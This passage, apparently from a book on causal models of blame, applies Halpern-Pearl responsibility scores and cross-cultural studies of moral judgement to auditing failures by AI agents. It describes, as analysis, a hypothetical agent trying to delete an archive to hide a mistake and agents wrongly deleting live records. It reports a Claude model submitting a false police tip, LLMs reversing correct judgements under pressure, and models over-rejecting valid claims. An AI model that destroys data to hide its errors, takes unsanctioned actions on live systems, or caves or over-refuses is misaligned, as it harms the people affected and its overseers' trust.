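The formula gives the user a higher causal score than the AI when he dictates the crime, and the AI a higher score when it chooses the crime, as people do. But its scores are much too extreme compared with people's average causal ratings, which were 82 for the user and 62 for the AI in the first story, and 51 and 80 in the second. The formula gives Adam and Ben equal scores, and a modeller could put either man ahead by adjusting the numbers slightly.

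An investigator may not have to guess c for an AI. If the developer has kept the same version of the system, the investigator can give it the same instruction a thousand times and count how often it commits the crime, which nobody can do with Ben. The count measures how open the outcome was, but not whether the AI chose it in any deeper sense. An AI that robs a bank once in a thousand runs might be exercising judgement or malfunctioning, and people might well blame it differently in the two cases.

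A formal model can record whether an agent is human by adding one variable, but the size of that variable's effect is not stable. The difference in favour of the machine was up to 40 points in the bank story, 2.6 in the largest driving sample and about zero for a wrongful swerve, and some studies found a difference in favour of the human. Even if the effect were stable, building it into an audit would be questionable. Awad and colleagues warn that if juries excuse the machine whenever a human has also erred, manufacturers will have too little reason to improve it. An audit that favoured the machine in the same way would have the same effect, even though the machine's error is usually the one an engineer can correct in every copy at once.

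## The same harm judged in different societies

Much of the evidence for the formal models comes from people in the United States and Britain who answered questions online. When researchers tested the failed poisoning case in Poland and Germany, a coincidental death had little or no effect on punishment. Differences between industrial societies and small traditional ones are larger.

### Ten societies and four offences

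In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues presented the same stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

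In the stories, someone hits another person, poisons a village well, takes somebody else's bag or eats a forbidden food. In some versions the act is deliberate, and in others it is an accident, such as mistaking the bag for one's own. Other versions don't state the intention but give the person a reason to act or a reason not to. These two contrasts had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them into "high" and "low" intent. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward it deserved, and what others would think of the person. They did not rate blame or causation. The three ratings were closely correlated, whereas among Cushman's American participants, the outcome affected judgments of punishment much more than judgments of wrongness.

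Across the ten societies, high intent made the odds of a judgement one point harsher about five times as high. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall in Yasawa or among the Himba. The fitted model implies that the factor would be about three in a society one standard deviation below the average and about eight in a society one standard deviation above it.

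The weight people gave to intent depended about as much on the offence as on the society. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, by 7 for poisoning the well and by only 1.5 for eating the forbidden food. Societies also disagreed most about theft. The Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans gave intent little or no weight for theft and poisoning, although participants generally considered these the most harmful of the four acts. A model that matched these judgements would therefore need to weight intent differently for each society and kind of harm.

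Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* objects that richer detail about each society would have cast doubt on whether the cases can be compared numerically at all. For example, taking a bag by mistake may mean something different where people share most of what they own. This objection is a good reason not to rely on the exact factors. It weakens less the finding that some groups barely distinguished the deliberate and accidental versions of the same story, because that finding compares people in the same place.

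### Which excuses people accept

Barrett and colleagues also told stories in which one person hits another. In some, the attacker is defending himself or needs to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In others, he has a history of mental illness, wrongly thinks he is breaking up a fight, or believes that hitting weak people is good for them because it toughens them.

Self-defence and the fire were strong excuses almost everywhere, including Yasawa, and often brought the ratings close to neutral. Mental illness and the mistaken belief about a fight were also strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but were no excuse in Yasawa. The belief about toughening people up was no excuse in any of the ten societies.

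Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is lower when the alternative would have left the agent worse off. Self-defence fits this discount because the alternative is to be hit. The discount therefore has broader support across societies than the formula's reliance on the agent's beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks he is stopping a fight has the same beliefs as a man who is stopping one, so the formula gives both the same score. To match the Yasawans' judgments, an analyst might have to calculate the score from the facts rather than from the man's beliefs.

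### Where other people's minds are private

Yasawans have a norm against speculating about what others are thinking, which anthropologists call "opacity of mind". In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues tested whether this norm explains Yasawans' judgements by comparing 151 Yasawans with 219 Fijians of Indian descent (Indo-Fijians) and 561 Canadians and Americans. Indo-Fijians live under the same government as Yasawans and also depend heavily on family ties, but they have no such norm.

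This study added failed attempts, in which someone intends harm but causes none. The table shows how much more punishment participants thought each act deserved than a harmless act with no bad intention, in points on a scale from −2 to 2. The figures are calculated from the differences that McNamara and colleagues report.

| Group | Accident | Failed attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
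| Yasawans | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| North Americans | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, while the other two groups did the reverse. The Yasawan gap was small, only borderline significant for punishment and a little clearer for how bad the act was. Yasawans still considered intention, since they judged successful attempts worst of all.

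Yasawans may also have understood the accidents differently. They rated them about midway between "on purpose" and "by accident", while the other groups rated them as clearly more accidental. If Yasawans doubt that such things happen purely by accident, part of the difference between the groups comes from what they think the agent had in mind. A modeller would then need to change both the beliefs assigned to the agent and the weight given to those beliefs.

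The Indo-Fijian results are evidence against explaining the pattern by a general contrast between individualist and community-minded cultures. An auditor also shouldn't set one weight per country, because a weight that suited one of these Fijian groups would misrank accidents and failed attempts for the other.

McNamara and colleagues then tried to change how much weight people gave to intent. Before each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them. For some stories, the Yasawans answered about ancestor spirits instead. Yasawans rated failed attempts almost a point more deserving of punishment after listing thoughts than after listing actions. After listing thoughts, they also now rated failed attempts 0.65 points more deserving of punishment than accidents. The exercise had no clear effect on the Canadians.

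The weight that people in a society give to intention can therefore change. An audit form that begins by asking what the agent was trying to do might increase it.

People who understand intention can also ignore it in some matters. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They believe that it brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, that innocent people suffer for it, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongdoing, even when they discuss incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that they are considering both blame and a more troubling question about society itself. Industrial societies also have rules that disregard intention. Barrett and colleagues mention speeding in Los Angeles, where a driver who did not mean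 to speed still gets the fine.

### One incident, two rankings

Suppose a company runs two AI agents with access to its order archive. One tries to delete the archive to hide a mistake and estimates a 90 per cent chance of success, but a permission check stops it. An hour later, the other runs a routine clean-up that it estimates has a 10 per cent chance of damaging the archive, and the archive is lost. Neither agent would have given up anything by holding back.

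The saboteur's degree of blameworthiness for the loss is 0.9 and the cleaner's is 0.1. The saboteur's degree of responsibility is 0 and the cleaner's is 1, because only the clean-up made a difference. A weighted sum combines the two scores:

severity = a × degree of blameworthiness + b × degree of responsibility

Ratings of failed attempts give a value for a, since those acts involve bad intent without harm, and ratings of accidents give a value for b.

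| Weights from | a | b | Saboteur | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Indo-Fijians | 1.27 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| North Americans | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The cleaner deserves more punishment with the Yasawan weights, while the saboteur deserves more with either of the other sets. The order changes when b is 0.8 times a, so the reversal would still occur even if Yasawans really judged accidents and failed attempts equally.

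A sum approximates punishment reasonably well in the two Fijian groups. For a successful attempt, it predicts 0.89 for Yasawans and 1.99 for Indo-Fijians, close to their actual ratings of 0.91 and 1.90. Its prediction for North Americans is too high, at 1.12 against an actual 0.73, because they punished failed attempts at least as severely as successful ones. It also overpredicts ratings of how bad the act was in all three groups.

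The two societies can agree on the equations, the beliefs and both formal scores, and still rank the agents differently. An auditor can represent that disagreement by changing two numbers, but has to decide which society's numbers to use.

### Roles and repair in Detroit and Japan

Other differences concern the position of the person who does the harm. In the late 1970s, American and Japanese researchers surveyed random samples of 678 people in Detroit, 600 in Yokohama and 640 in Kanazawa about everyday wrongdoing. In one story, a foreman anxious to keep up production causes a worker's injury. In another, a mother harms a four-year-old who will not stop crying. The researchers varied details such as the person's state of mind and whether someone else had influenced them.

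*Universals in Judging Wrongdoing* (1983) reports that most of what these surveys found about responsibility in Detroit also appeared in both Japanese cities. But Japanese respondents gave more weight than Americans to the person's role and the social context, and less to the deed itself.

*Punishment and the Individual in the United States and Japan* (Hamilton, Sanders and colleagues, 1988) reports a related difference in punishment. Where the cities differed, Detroit residents responded more to the offender's state of mind or the severity of the harm, and Kanazawa residents responded more to other people's influence. Japanese respondents were also more likely to want something done when the wrongdoer had authority over the victim. In Detroit, 69 per cent of people said that something should happen to the foreman, compared with 89 per cent in Kanazawa and 91 per cent in Yokohama. For the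 mother, the figures were 26, 56 and 51 per cent.

The degrees of responsibility and blameworthiness have no term for authority. A modeller could add one as another weighted factor, or represent the role as a duty in a model that uses normality. Cheung and colleagues' participants blamed an attacker more than the man who instructed him. The Japanese sensitivity to others' influence is a reason to check whether people elsewhere would do the same.

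The cities differed even more over what should happen next. When people answered in their own words about the foreman, 55 per cent of the suggestions in Kanazawa were to make amends in some way, compared with none in Detroit. In Detroit, 38 per cent of the suggestions were to demote him and 15 per cent to fire him, compared with 5 and 3 per cent in Kanazawa. Separate teams sorted the answers in each country, which may have widened the gap. But Hamilton and colleagues found that it remained large even when they counted every unclassified Detroit answer as making amends. The surveys are also nearly fifty years old. Still, a rule that removes an agent whenever its blame score is high would build in a response that people in Kanazawa rarely suggested.

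### A principal who arrived after the food poisoning

Weights cannot represent the blame placed on someone who had no part in the harm. *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* (Zemba, Young and Morris, 2006) describes a Japanese health minister who apologised and took a 20 per cent pay cut in 1996 because the ministry's negligence had let HIV contaminate blood products. The minister had joined the ministry long after the harm was done.

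Zemba and colleagues tested this kind of blame with 56 students in the United States and 60 in Japan. In their story, a school cook forgets to refrigerate eggs and a pupil gets food poisoning. In one version, the principal then retires and a new one takes over. These are the average responsibility ratings for that version, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 3.94 | 3.87 |
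| School | 2.94 | 3.84 |
| Principal at the time | 2.32 | 3.13 |
| New principal | 1.29 | 2.16 |

Both groups held the cook highly responsible, so the Japanese students still traced harm to individuals. But they also held the school more responsible than the other group did, and some of that responsibility extended to a new principal who could not have prevented the poisoning. Their view of the school statistically accounted for much of the difference between the countries in ratings of the principal. Across both groups, judgements of the school carried over more strongly to the principal when people thought he represented it.

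An earlier experiment with 325 residents of Kashiwa, near Tokyo, addressed another possible explanation, that "responsible" might just mean responsible for fixing the problem. In the scenario, a speeding delivery driver injured someone before the driver's new manager took over. People who held the new manager responsible tended to want him to apologise and lose pay. Once those answers were taken into account, ratings of his responsibility were not related to whether people thought he should improve safety training.

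Every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the new principal a degree of responsibility of 0, because nothing he did affected whether the pupil fell ill. His degree of blame is also 0, and multiplying either score by a larger weight leaves it at 0. To match the Japanese ratings, a modeller would have to treat the school as an agent and add a rule that passes some of its blame to whoever represents it:

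representative's blame = own blame + r × group's blame

If we measure from the bottom of the scale and assume that the new principal has no blame of his own, r is about 0.41 for the Japanese students and 0.15 for the Americans. These figures are rough. Setting r only adjusts a parameter, whereas deciding that a school can be to blame, and that its blame can pass to a newcomer, changes what the model contains.

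A similar question arises when a company replaces its AI agent with a new version after an accident. The new version did not cause the accident, so any blame it inherits must come from a rule about what it represents.

### Whether people see different causes

The new principal's case concerns blame for someone who was not a cause. Psychologists have also asked whether people in different societies identify different causes. In Morris and Peng's *Culture and Cause* (1994), American and Chinese students differed in how they explained social events, but not physical ones. In reports of the same crimes, English-language newspapers relied more on the offender's character to explain what happened, while Chinese-language newspapers put more emphasis on circumstances.

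Later work makes this contrast look less general. Researchers in Taiwan repeated the comparison with local students and could not reproduce the result. *News reporting in the West and the East* compared the *New York Times* with the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* and found that their explanations differed for adult crime, but not for youth crime or media scandals. In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, reminders of Chinese culture led students to explain behaviour more by circumstances, and reminders of American culture led them to explain it more by character. Adults born before China's economic reforms of 1978 did not respond to the reminders. As in Yasawa, what people have just been thinking about can change their judgement.

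Distance along a causal chain may matter too. *The Ripple Effect* reports four studies in which people from East Asian backgrounds were more aware of an event's indirect consequences than people from Western backgrounds. The difference also appeared in measures of responsibility. Some models reduce responsibility for remote harms, as a measure of robustness would in the case of the match that led to an insurance executive's suicide. These models might therefore need a smaller reduction for some populations.

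Evidence about physical causes is closer to what the structural definitions cover. *Weighing Up Physical Causes* (2009) describes cultural differences in explanation as well established for social events but disputed for physical ones. Its participants in Germany, China and Tonga chose which of two things was the ultimate cause of a physical interaction, in tasks with varied wording and content. This is causal selection, so a preference for either one would not contradict the Halpern-Pearl definition.

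None of these cross-cultural comparisons tested preemption or overdetermination, and none changed a rule while keeping the causal structure the same, as the login experiments did. If people agree more about physical events than social ones, the near-unanimous verdict on the billiard balls is a better candidate for use across societies than the ratings of Lauren and Jane, which depended on a company's policy. The wrongdoers in these comparisons were people or organisations, so the results don't show whether observers elsewhere would be as lenient towards machines as some of the participants who judged the bank theft and the car crashes.

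## Auditing a team of software agents after a failure

An auditor has to compute formal scores before multiplying them by the weights that differ between societies. Suppose a company runs a team of five software agents. A planner proposes deleting a database that looks like an old copy. Three reviewers vote on the proposal, which needs two approvals, and all three approve. An executor then deletes the database, which turns out to hold live customer records.

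### The scores for one deletion

A model of the incident needs seven variables, all of which equal 1 in the actual case:

- P: the planner proposes the deletion.
- A1, A2, A3: the first, second and third reviewers approve. A1 = P, A2 = P and A3 = P.
- V: the proposal passes. V = 1 if at least two of A1, A2 and A3 equal 1.
- E: the executor runs the deletion. E = V.
- D: the company loses the database. D = E.

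The loss depended on both the planner's proposal and the executor's command, so each of those two agents has a degree of responsibility of 1. Each reviewer's degree is 1/2, because its vote would have decided the result only if one other reviewer had refused. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, any two reviewers together are a cause, as in the game with three urns.

These scores assume that the executor waits for all three votes. If it starts as soon as the second approval arrives, the third reviewer is like Billy, whose rock arrived too late. In a model that records which approvals took effect, the late reviewer scores 0 and, by Chockler and Halpern's count, the other two score 1 each.

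An agent's degree of blameworthiness depends on what it believed. If all three agents put the chance that the database was live at 2 per cent, none of them scores more than .02 for the loss of live records. A reviewer who was certain that both colleagues would approve scores 0 whatever it believed about the database, because its own vote could not raise the chance of deletion. If each of the three was certain that the other two would approve, they all score 0. An audit that relied on this score alone would excuse reviewers for assuming that everyone else would approve the proposal.

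Because the case is invented, we can only infer how people would rate it from the earlier experiments. People would probably hold each reviewer more than half as responsible as someone whose vote decided the result, since ratings of committee members fell more slowly than the formula implies. They would also be unlikely to rate the planner and executor equally. If the executor is a simple script that runs any approved plan, it resembles the AI that hacked a bank on orders, and people would probably blame the planner more. If it could have checked the database and refused, it is closer to Ben, the hired attacker, whom people blamed more than the man who instructed him.

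A reviewer that was specifically assigned to check for live data, and skipped the check, would probably move well up the ranking. The company probably would too, since participants in the bank study blamed the AI's developer heavily. But this model has no variable for anyone who built the team or gave it permission to delete things.

### Dividing one loss among five agents

Chockler and Halpern's scores for the five agents add up to 3.5, which makes them awkward to use for dividing a single loss. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared methods for doing that in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They start from the gap between a team's average performance and the best it could have achieved, then calculate how much of that gap each subset of agents could have closed by acting as well as possible while the others carried on as before.

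Their five methods turn these answers into blame scores:

- **Marginal contribution** is the amount that the agent could have closed alone.
- **The Shapley value** lets agents switch to their best behaviour one at a time. It averages the improvement at each agent's turn over every possible order.
- **The Banzhaf index** averages the agent's added improvement over all subsets of the other agents, giving each subset equal weight.
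- **Average participation** divides what each subset could have closed equally among its relevant members, then averages over subsets.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have closed.

The methods measure average performance, but we can use the deleted database as a simple test by counting its loss as a gap of 1. The planner and the executor could each have closed the gap alone. Any two reviewers could have closed it together, but no single reviewer could.

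| Method | Planner | Executor | Each reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Average participation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Max-efficient rationality | Any split of 1 between planner and executor | | 0 | 1 |

All the methods produce the same ranking except the last, which doesn't settle how to split the blame between planner and executor. But the proportions differ greatly. The planner gets 3.5 times as much blame as a reviewer under the Shapley value and only 1.2 times as much under average participation. If a company set penalties in proportion to these scores, its choice of method would affect the penalties as much as anything in the logs.

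Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among the methods by formal criteria. Total blame should not exceed the gap, and ideally should equal it. Agents that contribute equally should get equal blame, and agents that never make a difference should get none. An agent should never get more blame for adopting a policy that improves the team's performance. They prove that no method can always meet all of these requirements if total blame must equal the gap. The Shapley value violates the last requirement, so an agent can lower its blame by performing worse. Average participation, which they designed as a compromise, assigns less total blame and meets a weaker version of that requirement.

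Two simulations tested the methods. In one, two agents steer a single figure across a grid with hazards, and the second agent can override the first at a penalty. The second agent performs best when it has an accurate picture of its partner, but the Shapley value and Banzhaf index gave it the least blame when its picture was inaccurate. In the other, four agents move through a graph and earn rewards if enough of them choose the lower level. Marginal contribution assigned no blame when at least two agents had to change their behaviour to improve the result. Reviewers who approve something 3–0 are in the same position, because no single changed vote would reverse the decision. This is a good reason not to use marginal contribution to audit committees.

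An auditor may have to estimate the agents' policies from their past behaviour. In the simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead consider every policy that fits the evidence and assign each agent the lowest resulting score. This method never overblames an agent, but it assigns less blame as the evidence gets weaker.

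### Agents that react to one another

A year later, the same researchers turned from average performance to single outcomes. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) studied teams whose members act repeatedly, each seeing only part of the situation. They argue that the Halpern-Pearl definition goes wrong when one agent acts in response to another.

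In their example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The modified definition lets the analyst keep the wine poisoned while moving the antidote to it, which saves the victim. The bodyguard's choice therefore counts as a cause of the death, although the assassin would have poisoned the unprotected drink either way. Adding normality makes the result worse in this case, because then nothing counts as a cause.

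The paper's own definition starts from a set of actions that passes the but-for test as a group. It counts an action as part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation as it actually had, and treats the other actions as background conditions. Since changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, that action is the only cause.

They also found a loophole in the scoring. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass and would have tried again a moment later if the first attempt had not happened. Under Alechina and colleagues' scoring, this assassin scores 1/2, because the analyst has to hold fixed the fact that the second attempt did not happen, while an assassin with no such plan scores 1. Software often retries failed commands automatically, so an executor programmed to repeat its deletion would halve its score. Triantafyllou and colleagues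 close the loophole by not lowering an agent's score when the actions held fixed are its own.

The definitions were tested on 250 simulated card games in which two teams of two bid for prizes and one team failed to win. In games where that team took 12 actions, the Halpern-Pearl definition usually counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though the players would have had different information. Correcting such violations changed the agents' scores by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the scoring method. Even a simple five-round draw had 19 combinations of cause and background conditions.

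Neither study compared its scores with human ratings. In both, the researchers judged methods by formal criteria and their own intuitions about examples, so the results can show that a method is consistent or hard to exploit, but not that it matches the blame people assign. The bodyguard case would be worth testing on participants, because the proposed definition depends on the intuition that the bodyguard did not cause the death.

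### Getting equations out of a log

The database model was supplied in advance, but a real investigator starts with messages and commands. If the log records a single 3–0 vote, the rule could require one, two or three approvals, giving each reviewer a score of 1/3, 1/2 or 1 respectively. The investigator cannot tell from the log which rule applied, so they have to find it in the software's settings.

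The log may also omit how the reviewers influenced one another. Suppose the second and third reviewers saw the first one's vote and would have copied it whichever way it went. The equations become A2 = A1 and A3 = A1, and the first reviewer's score rises from 1/2 to 1, while the others stay at 1/2. An investigator can detect this only if the log records what each agent read as well as what it sent. Even then, the investigator can't assume that an agent acted on everything it read. As with the two rocks, the result also depends on which variables the model includes.

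With deterministic software, an investigator who can restore the exact starting state can check an equation by rerunning the system with one thing changed. Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so rerunning them shows how often something happens but doesn't establish what would have happened on the occasion in question.

Suppose the planner's message included the claim "backup verified", and a reviewer approved. The reviewer is then rerun a thousand times with the claim and a thousand times without it, and approves half the time in each set. Different models fit these figures, and no number of reruns can distinguish them. In one, the claim never changes the decision, so the reviewer would certainly have approved without it. In another, the claim always reverses the decision, turning approvals into refusals as often as refusals into approvals, so the reviewer would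 certainly have refused without it.

Triantafyllou and colleagues point out this problem and choose a class of models that excludes some of the stranger answers. In the reviewer's case, their choice implies that the vote would have stayed the same. The choice is sensible, but it is still an assumption. A developer can reduce the need for it by saving the random numbers behind each decision, so that an investigator can rerun the actual software with the same numbers and a different message. In their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues avoided the practical difficulty by assuming full knowledge of both the random factors and the agents' policies.

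### How much computation an audit needs

Even with a correct model, finding causes can take a long time. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves every case of them in polynomial time.

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) establishes the computational complexity for the updated definition of actual causation and reviews earlier results for the original definition. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding result for the modified definition.

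| Version | Difficulty of deciding whether a candidate is a cause |
|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if all variables are yes-or-no, Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general |
| Updated | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᵖ-complete |

D₁ᵖ combines an NP question, which asks whether a solution exists, with a coNP question, which asks whether none exists. For the modified definition, the analyst must show that holding some set of facts fixed reveals the dependence, and that no smaller part of the candidate cause would do. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, and there the analyst must find a setting that survives every possible check. D₂ᵖ combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with one of the opposite kind. The modified definition is therefore the easiest of the three to apply in general, which adds to the case for using it in audits.

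An auditor usually wants to find all the causes of a failure, not just one. Earlier exact software returned a single smallest cause. In the database case, it could return only the planner and omit the reviewers. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm is the first proven to find every actual cause and nothing else. It works backwards from the outcome to find which combinations of earlier events could have led to a different result.

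In the worst case, the algorithm needs roughly 3ⁿ checks, where n is the number of variables that can influence the outcome, because each variable can be part of the candidate cause, held fixed, or left alone. The database model has six such variables, which gives 729 combinations. Fifteen variables give about 14 million, and thirty give about 200 trillion. Shortcuts reduce the work considerably, and Woydt and colleagues report that the algorithm is practical for random yes-or-no models with up to 15 variables, which is enough to model a small committee but not a day of activity by hundreds of agents.

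Restricting the model can make the problem easier. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use fault trees, diagrams that break a system's failure down into component failures joined by "and" and "or". *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows that finding causes in them is easier than in general models under both the updated and modified definitions. The basic database model fits this format because the vote passes if the first and second reviewers approve, or the first and third, or the second and third. The version with a late third vote does not fit because standard fault trees have no "not", which is needed in cases of preemption to represent the backup that did not take effect.

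The other way is to sample. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces exhaustive search through a team's possible actions with a tree search that samples them. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) propose a more general method called probabilistic causal impact. Applying the definition of actual cause means checking whether the outcome depends on the suspect event when at least one set of facts is held fixed. Their method draws many such sets at random. It tests whether changing the event changes the outcome and whether leaving it alone preserves the outcome, then averages the results into a graded score.

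The main example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not have helped, because she would then have failed the credit check. Changing only her credit would not have helped either, so the but-for test finds no cause. SHAP, a popular tool for scoring the inputs to a prediction, divides responsibility about equally between gender and credit. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, her gender counts as the cause. The new method also ranks gender first.

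The method agreed with the formal definition in all ten checks on a synthetic model, and it also worked on models too large for exact search to finish within an hour on inexpensive hardware. Under stated conditions, its score is positive exactly when an event is an actual cause. But random sampling can miss a dependence that only a rare set of facts reveals, so in the worst case the method needs no less computation than exact search. It also needs a fitted causal model of the system, and the ten checks did not test whether its results match human judgments.

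### Language models as investigators

Instead of writing equations, a company can give the whole log to a language model and ask which agent was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which tests this on failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best method in the original study named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

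A later method from 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* by West, Weng and colleagues, prompts the model to reason about what a corrected action would have changed. It raised accuracy at finding the faulty step from about 17 to 47 per cent on the benchmark's automatically generated teams, and from 12 to 29 per cent on the hand-built ones. These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do.

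The benchmark's answer key is a more lasting limitation. It defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, which is a but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. In the database case, the decisive error would be the planner's. It could not be any reviewer's, because correcting one approval would leave two others in place. A model could therefore score 100 per cent and still be unable to detect that a review process has failed.

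A different task is to predict what people would say. *MoCa* (Nie and colleagues, 2023) collected stories from psychology experiments and found that newer language models agreed with people more often overall, but weighted factors such as norms and intention differently than people did. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve agreement by combining a language model with the formal definition. In this method, originally called AC-Reason, the model identifies the events in a story and judges whether each was an actual cause, necessary, sufficient, intended or a violation of a norm. A fixed procedure then turns these judgements into a yes-or-no answer.

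On an existing test of causal and intention questions, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 66.84 to 75.51 per cent, above the human average of 69.60. The correct answer is whatever most participants said, so when a story divides people 51 to 49, almost half of them are marked wrong. The model's higher score therefore doesn't show that it understands causes better than people do. On a new set of 1,093 stories, most of which another language model had rewritten from the originals, the best result was 71.82 per cent. Four people who tried 100 of these stories averaged 65.75 per cent.

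One of the stories is a version of the case in which Janet and Kate fail to oil a machine. Oiling it is not Kate's job, but here she notices that Janet has forgotten and does nothing. Most people say that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. The method gives the same answer because it checks what Kate knew, which the structural score leaves out.

These results are promising for a first sorting of suspects, but they show only the least demanding level of agreement. The questions have yes-or-no answers and mostly concern cause, so the results don't establish that a model can rank five agents by how much people would blame them. Zhang and colleagues' analysis also suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on whether an event was necessary and made little use of whether it was an actual cause. A model that does this would be least reliable when several agents overdetermine a harm.

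Pressure on a language model used in the audit is another problem, because the companies under investigation will often supply both the evidence and an opinion about it. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested models on 454 causal claims with answers from experts. When a user challenged them, even leading models often reversed their correct rejections of flawed claims. Some models were also too cautious. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60 per cent of valid claims about associations, and GPT-5.2 said that 92 per cent of questions about what would have happened otherwise depended on missing information. Chang reduced these errors by having a second model check whether the first model's answer followed from the reasoning it gave. An auditor could use the same check, though it would not catch reasoning that is consistent but wrong.

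### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

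In the simplest causal model, the false tip depends on three things: someone gave the AI model a task, someone allowed it to use the live internet, and it submitted the form. All three were necessary, so each scores 1. If the outcome is instead wasted police work, and the spam label prevented any, every score is 0 because there is nothing to explain. If the outcome is the delay, the missing or late check is a cause, and so is the tip, since without it there would have been nothing to report. The auditor has to decide which outcome matters before any formula can help.

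These few facts leave out most of what an audit of blame would need:

- the exact instructions, and any restriction that the model worked around
- what the model could tell about whether the site and the murders were real
- how often the same model submits a tip when given the same task again
- who had the job of monitoring its internet use, and what they saw during the two months

The first two bear on the model's degree of blameworthiness, and the third bears on how foreseeable the tip was to the people who set the task. The last determines whose failure to act should count.

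### When the law presumes the cause

Courts sometimes have to decide without a complete causal model. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical for that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

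A court can also order the company to disclose evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, so it has a reason to produce the logs it holds. It could then use a structural model in its defence, for instance to show that another system deleted the data first.

When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. This rule is closer to Chockler and Halpern's scores, which let several agents be fully responsible at once, than to the Shapley value, which divides one loss among them. A method like the Shapley value becomes useful afterwards, when the companies have to settle their shares among themselves.

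The rules would not help the owner of the deleted database, because the directive compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the same agents had deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could rely on the presumptions without knowing how many reviewers had voted.

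## Limiting an AI agent's choices by the blame they would carry

Legal presumptions help after someone's photographs are lost, but a constraint has to work before the agent acts, when it knows only its options and how likely each is to go wrong. The degree of blameworthiness suits this purpose because it uses only the chances and costs at that point.

### A patch and two verdicts

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers has a patch to install. Installing it now carries a .10 chance of an outage. Testing it overnight first lowers the chance to .02 but costs 20 more in staff time and delay. The company forbids any act whose degree of blameworthiness for an outage is above .05.

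Deploying now raises the chance of an outage by .08, and the formula discounts that figure for the cost of waiting:

- With N = 100, the score is .08 × (100 − 20)/100 = .064, so the limit forbids the deployment.
- With N = 40, the score is .08 × (40 − 20)/40 = .04, so the limit allows it.

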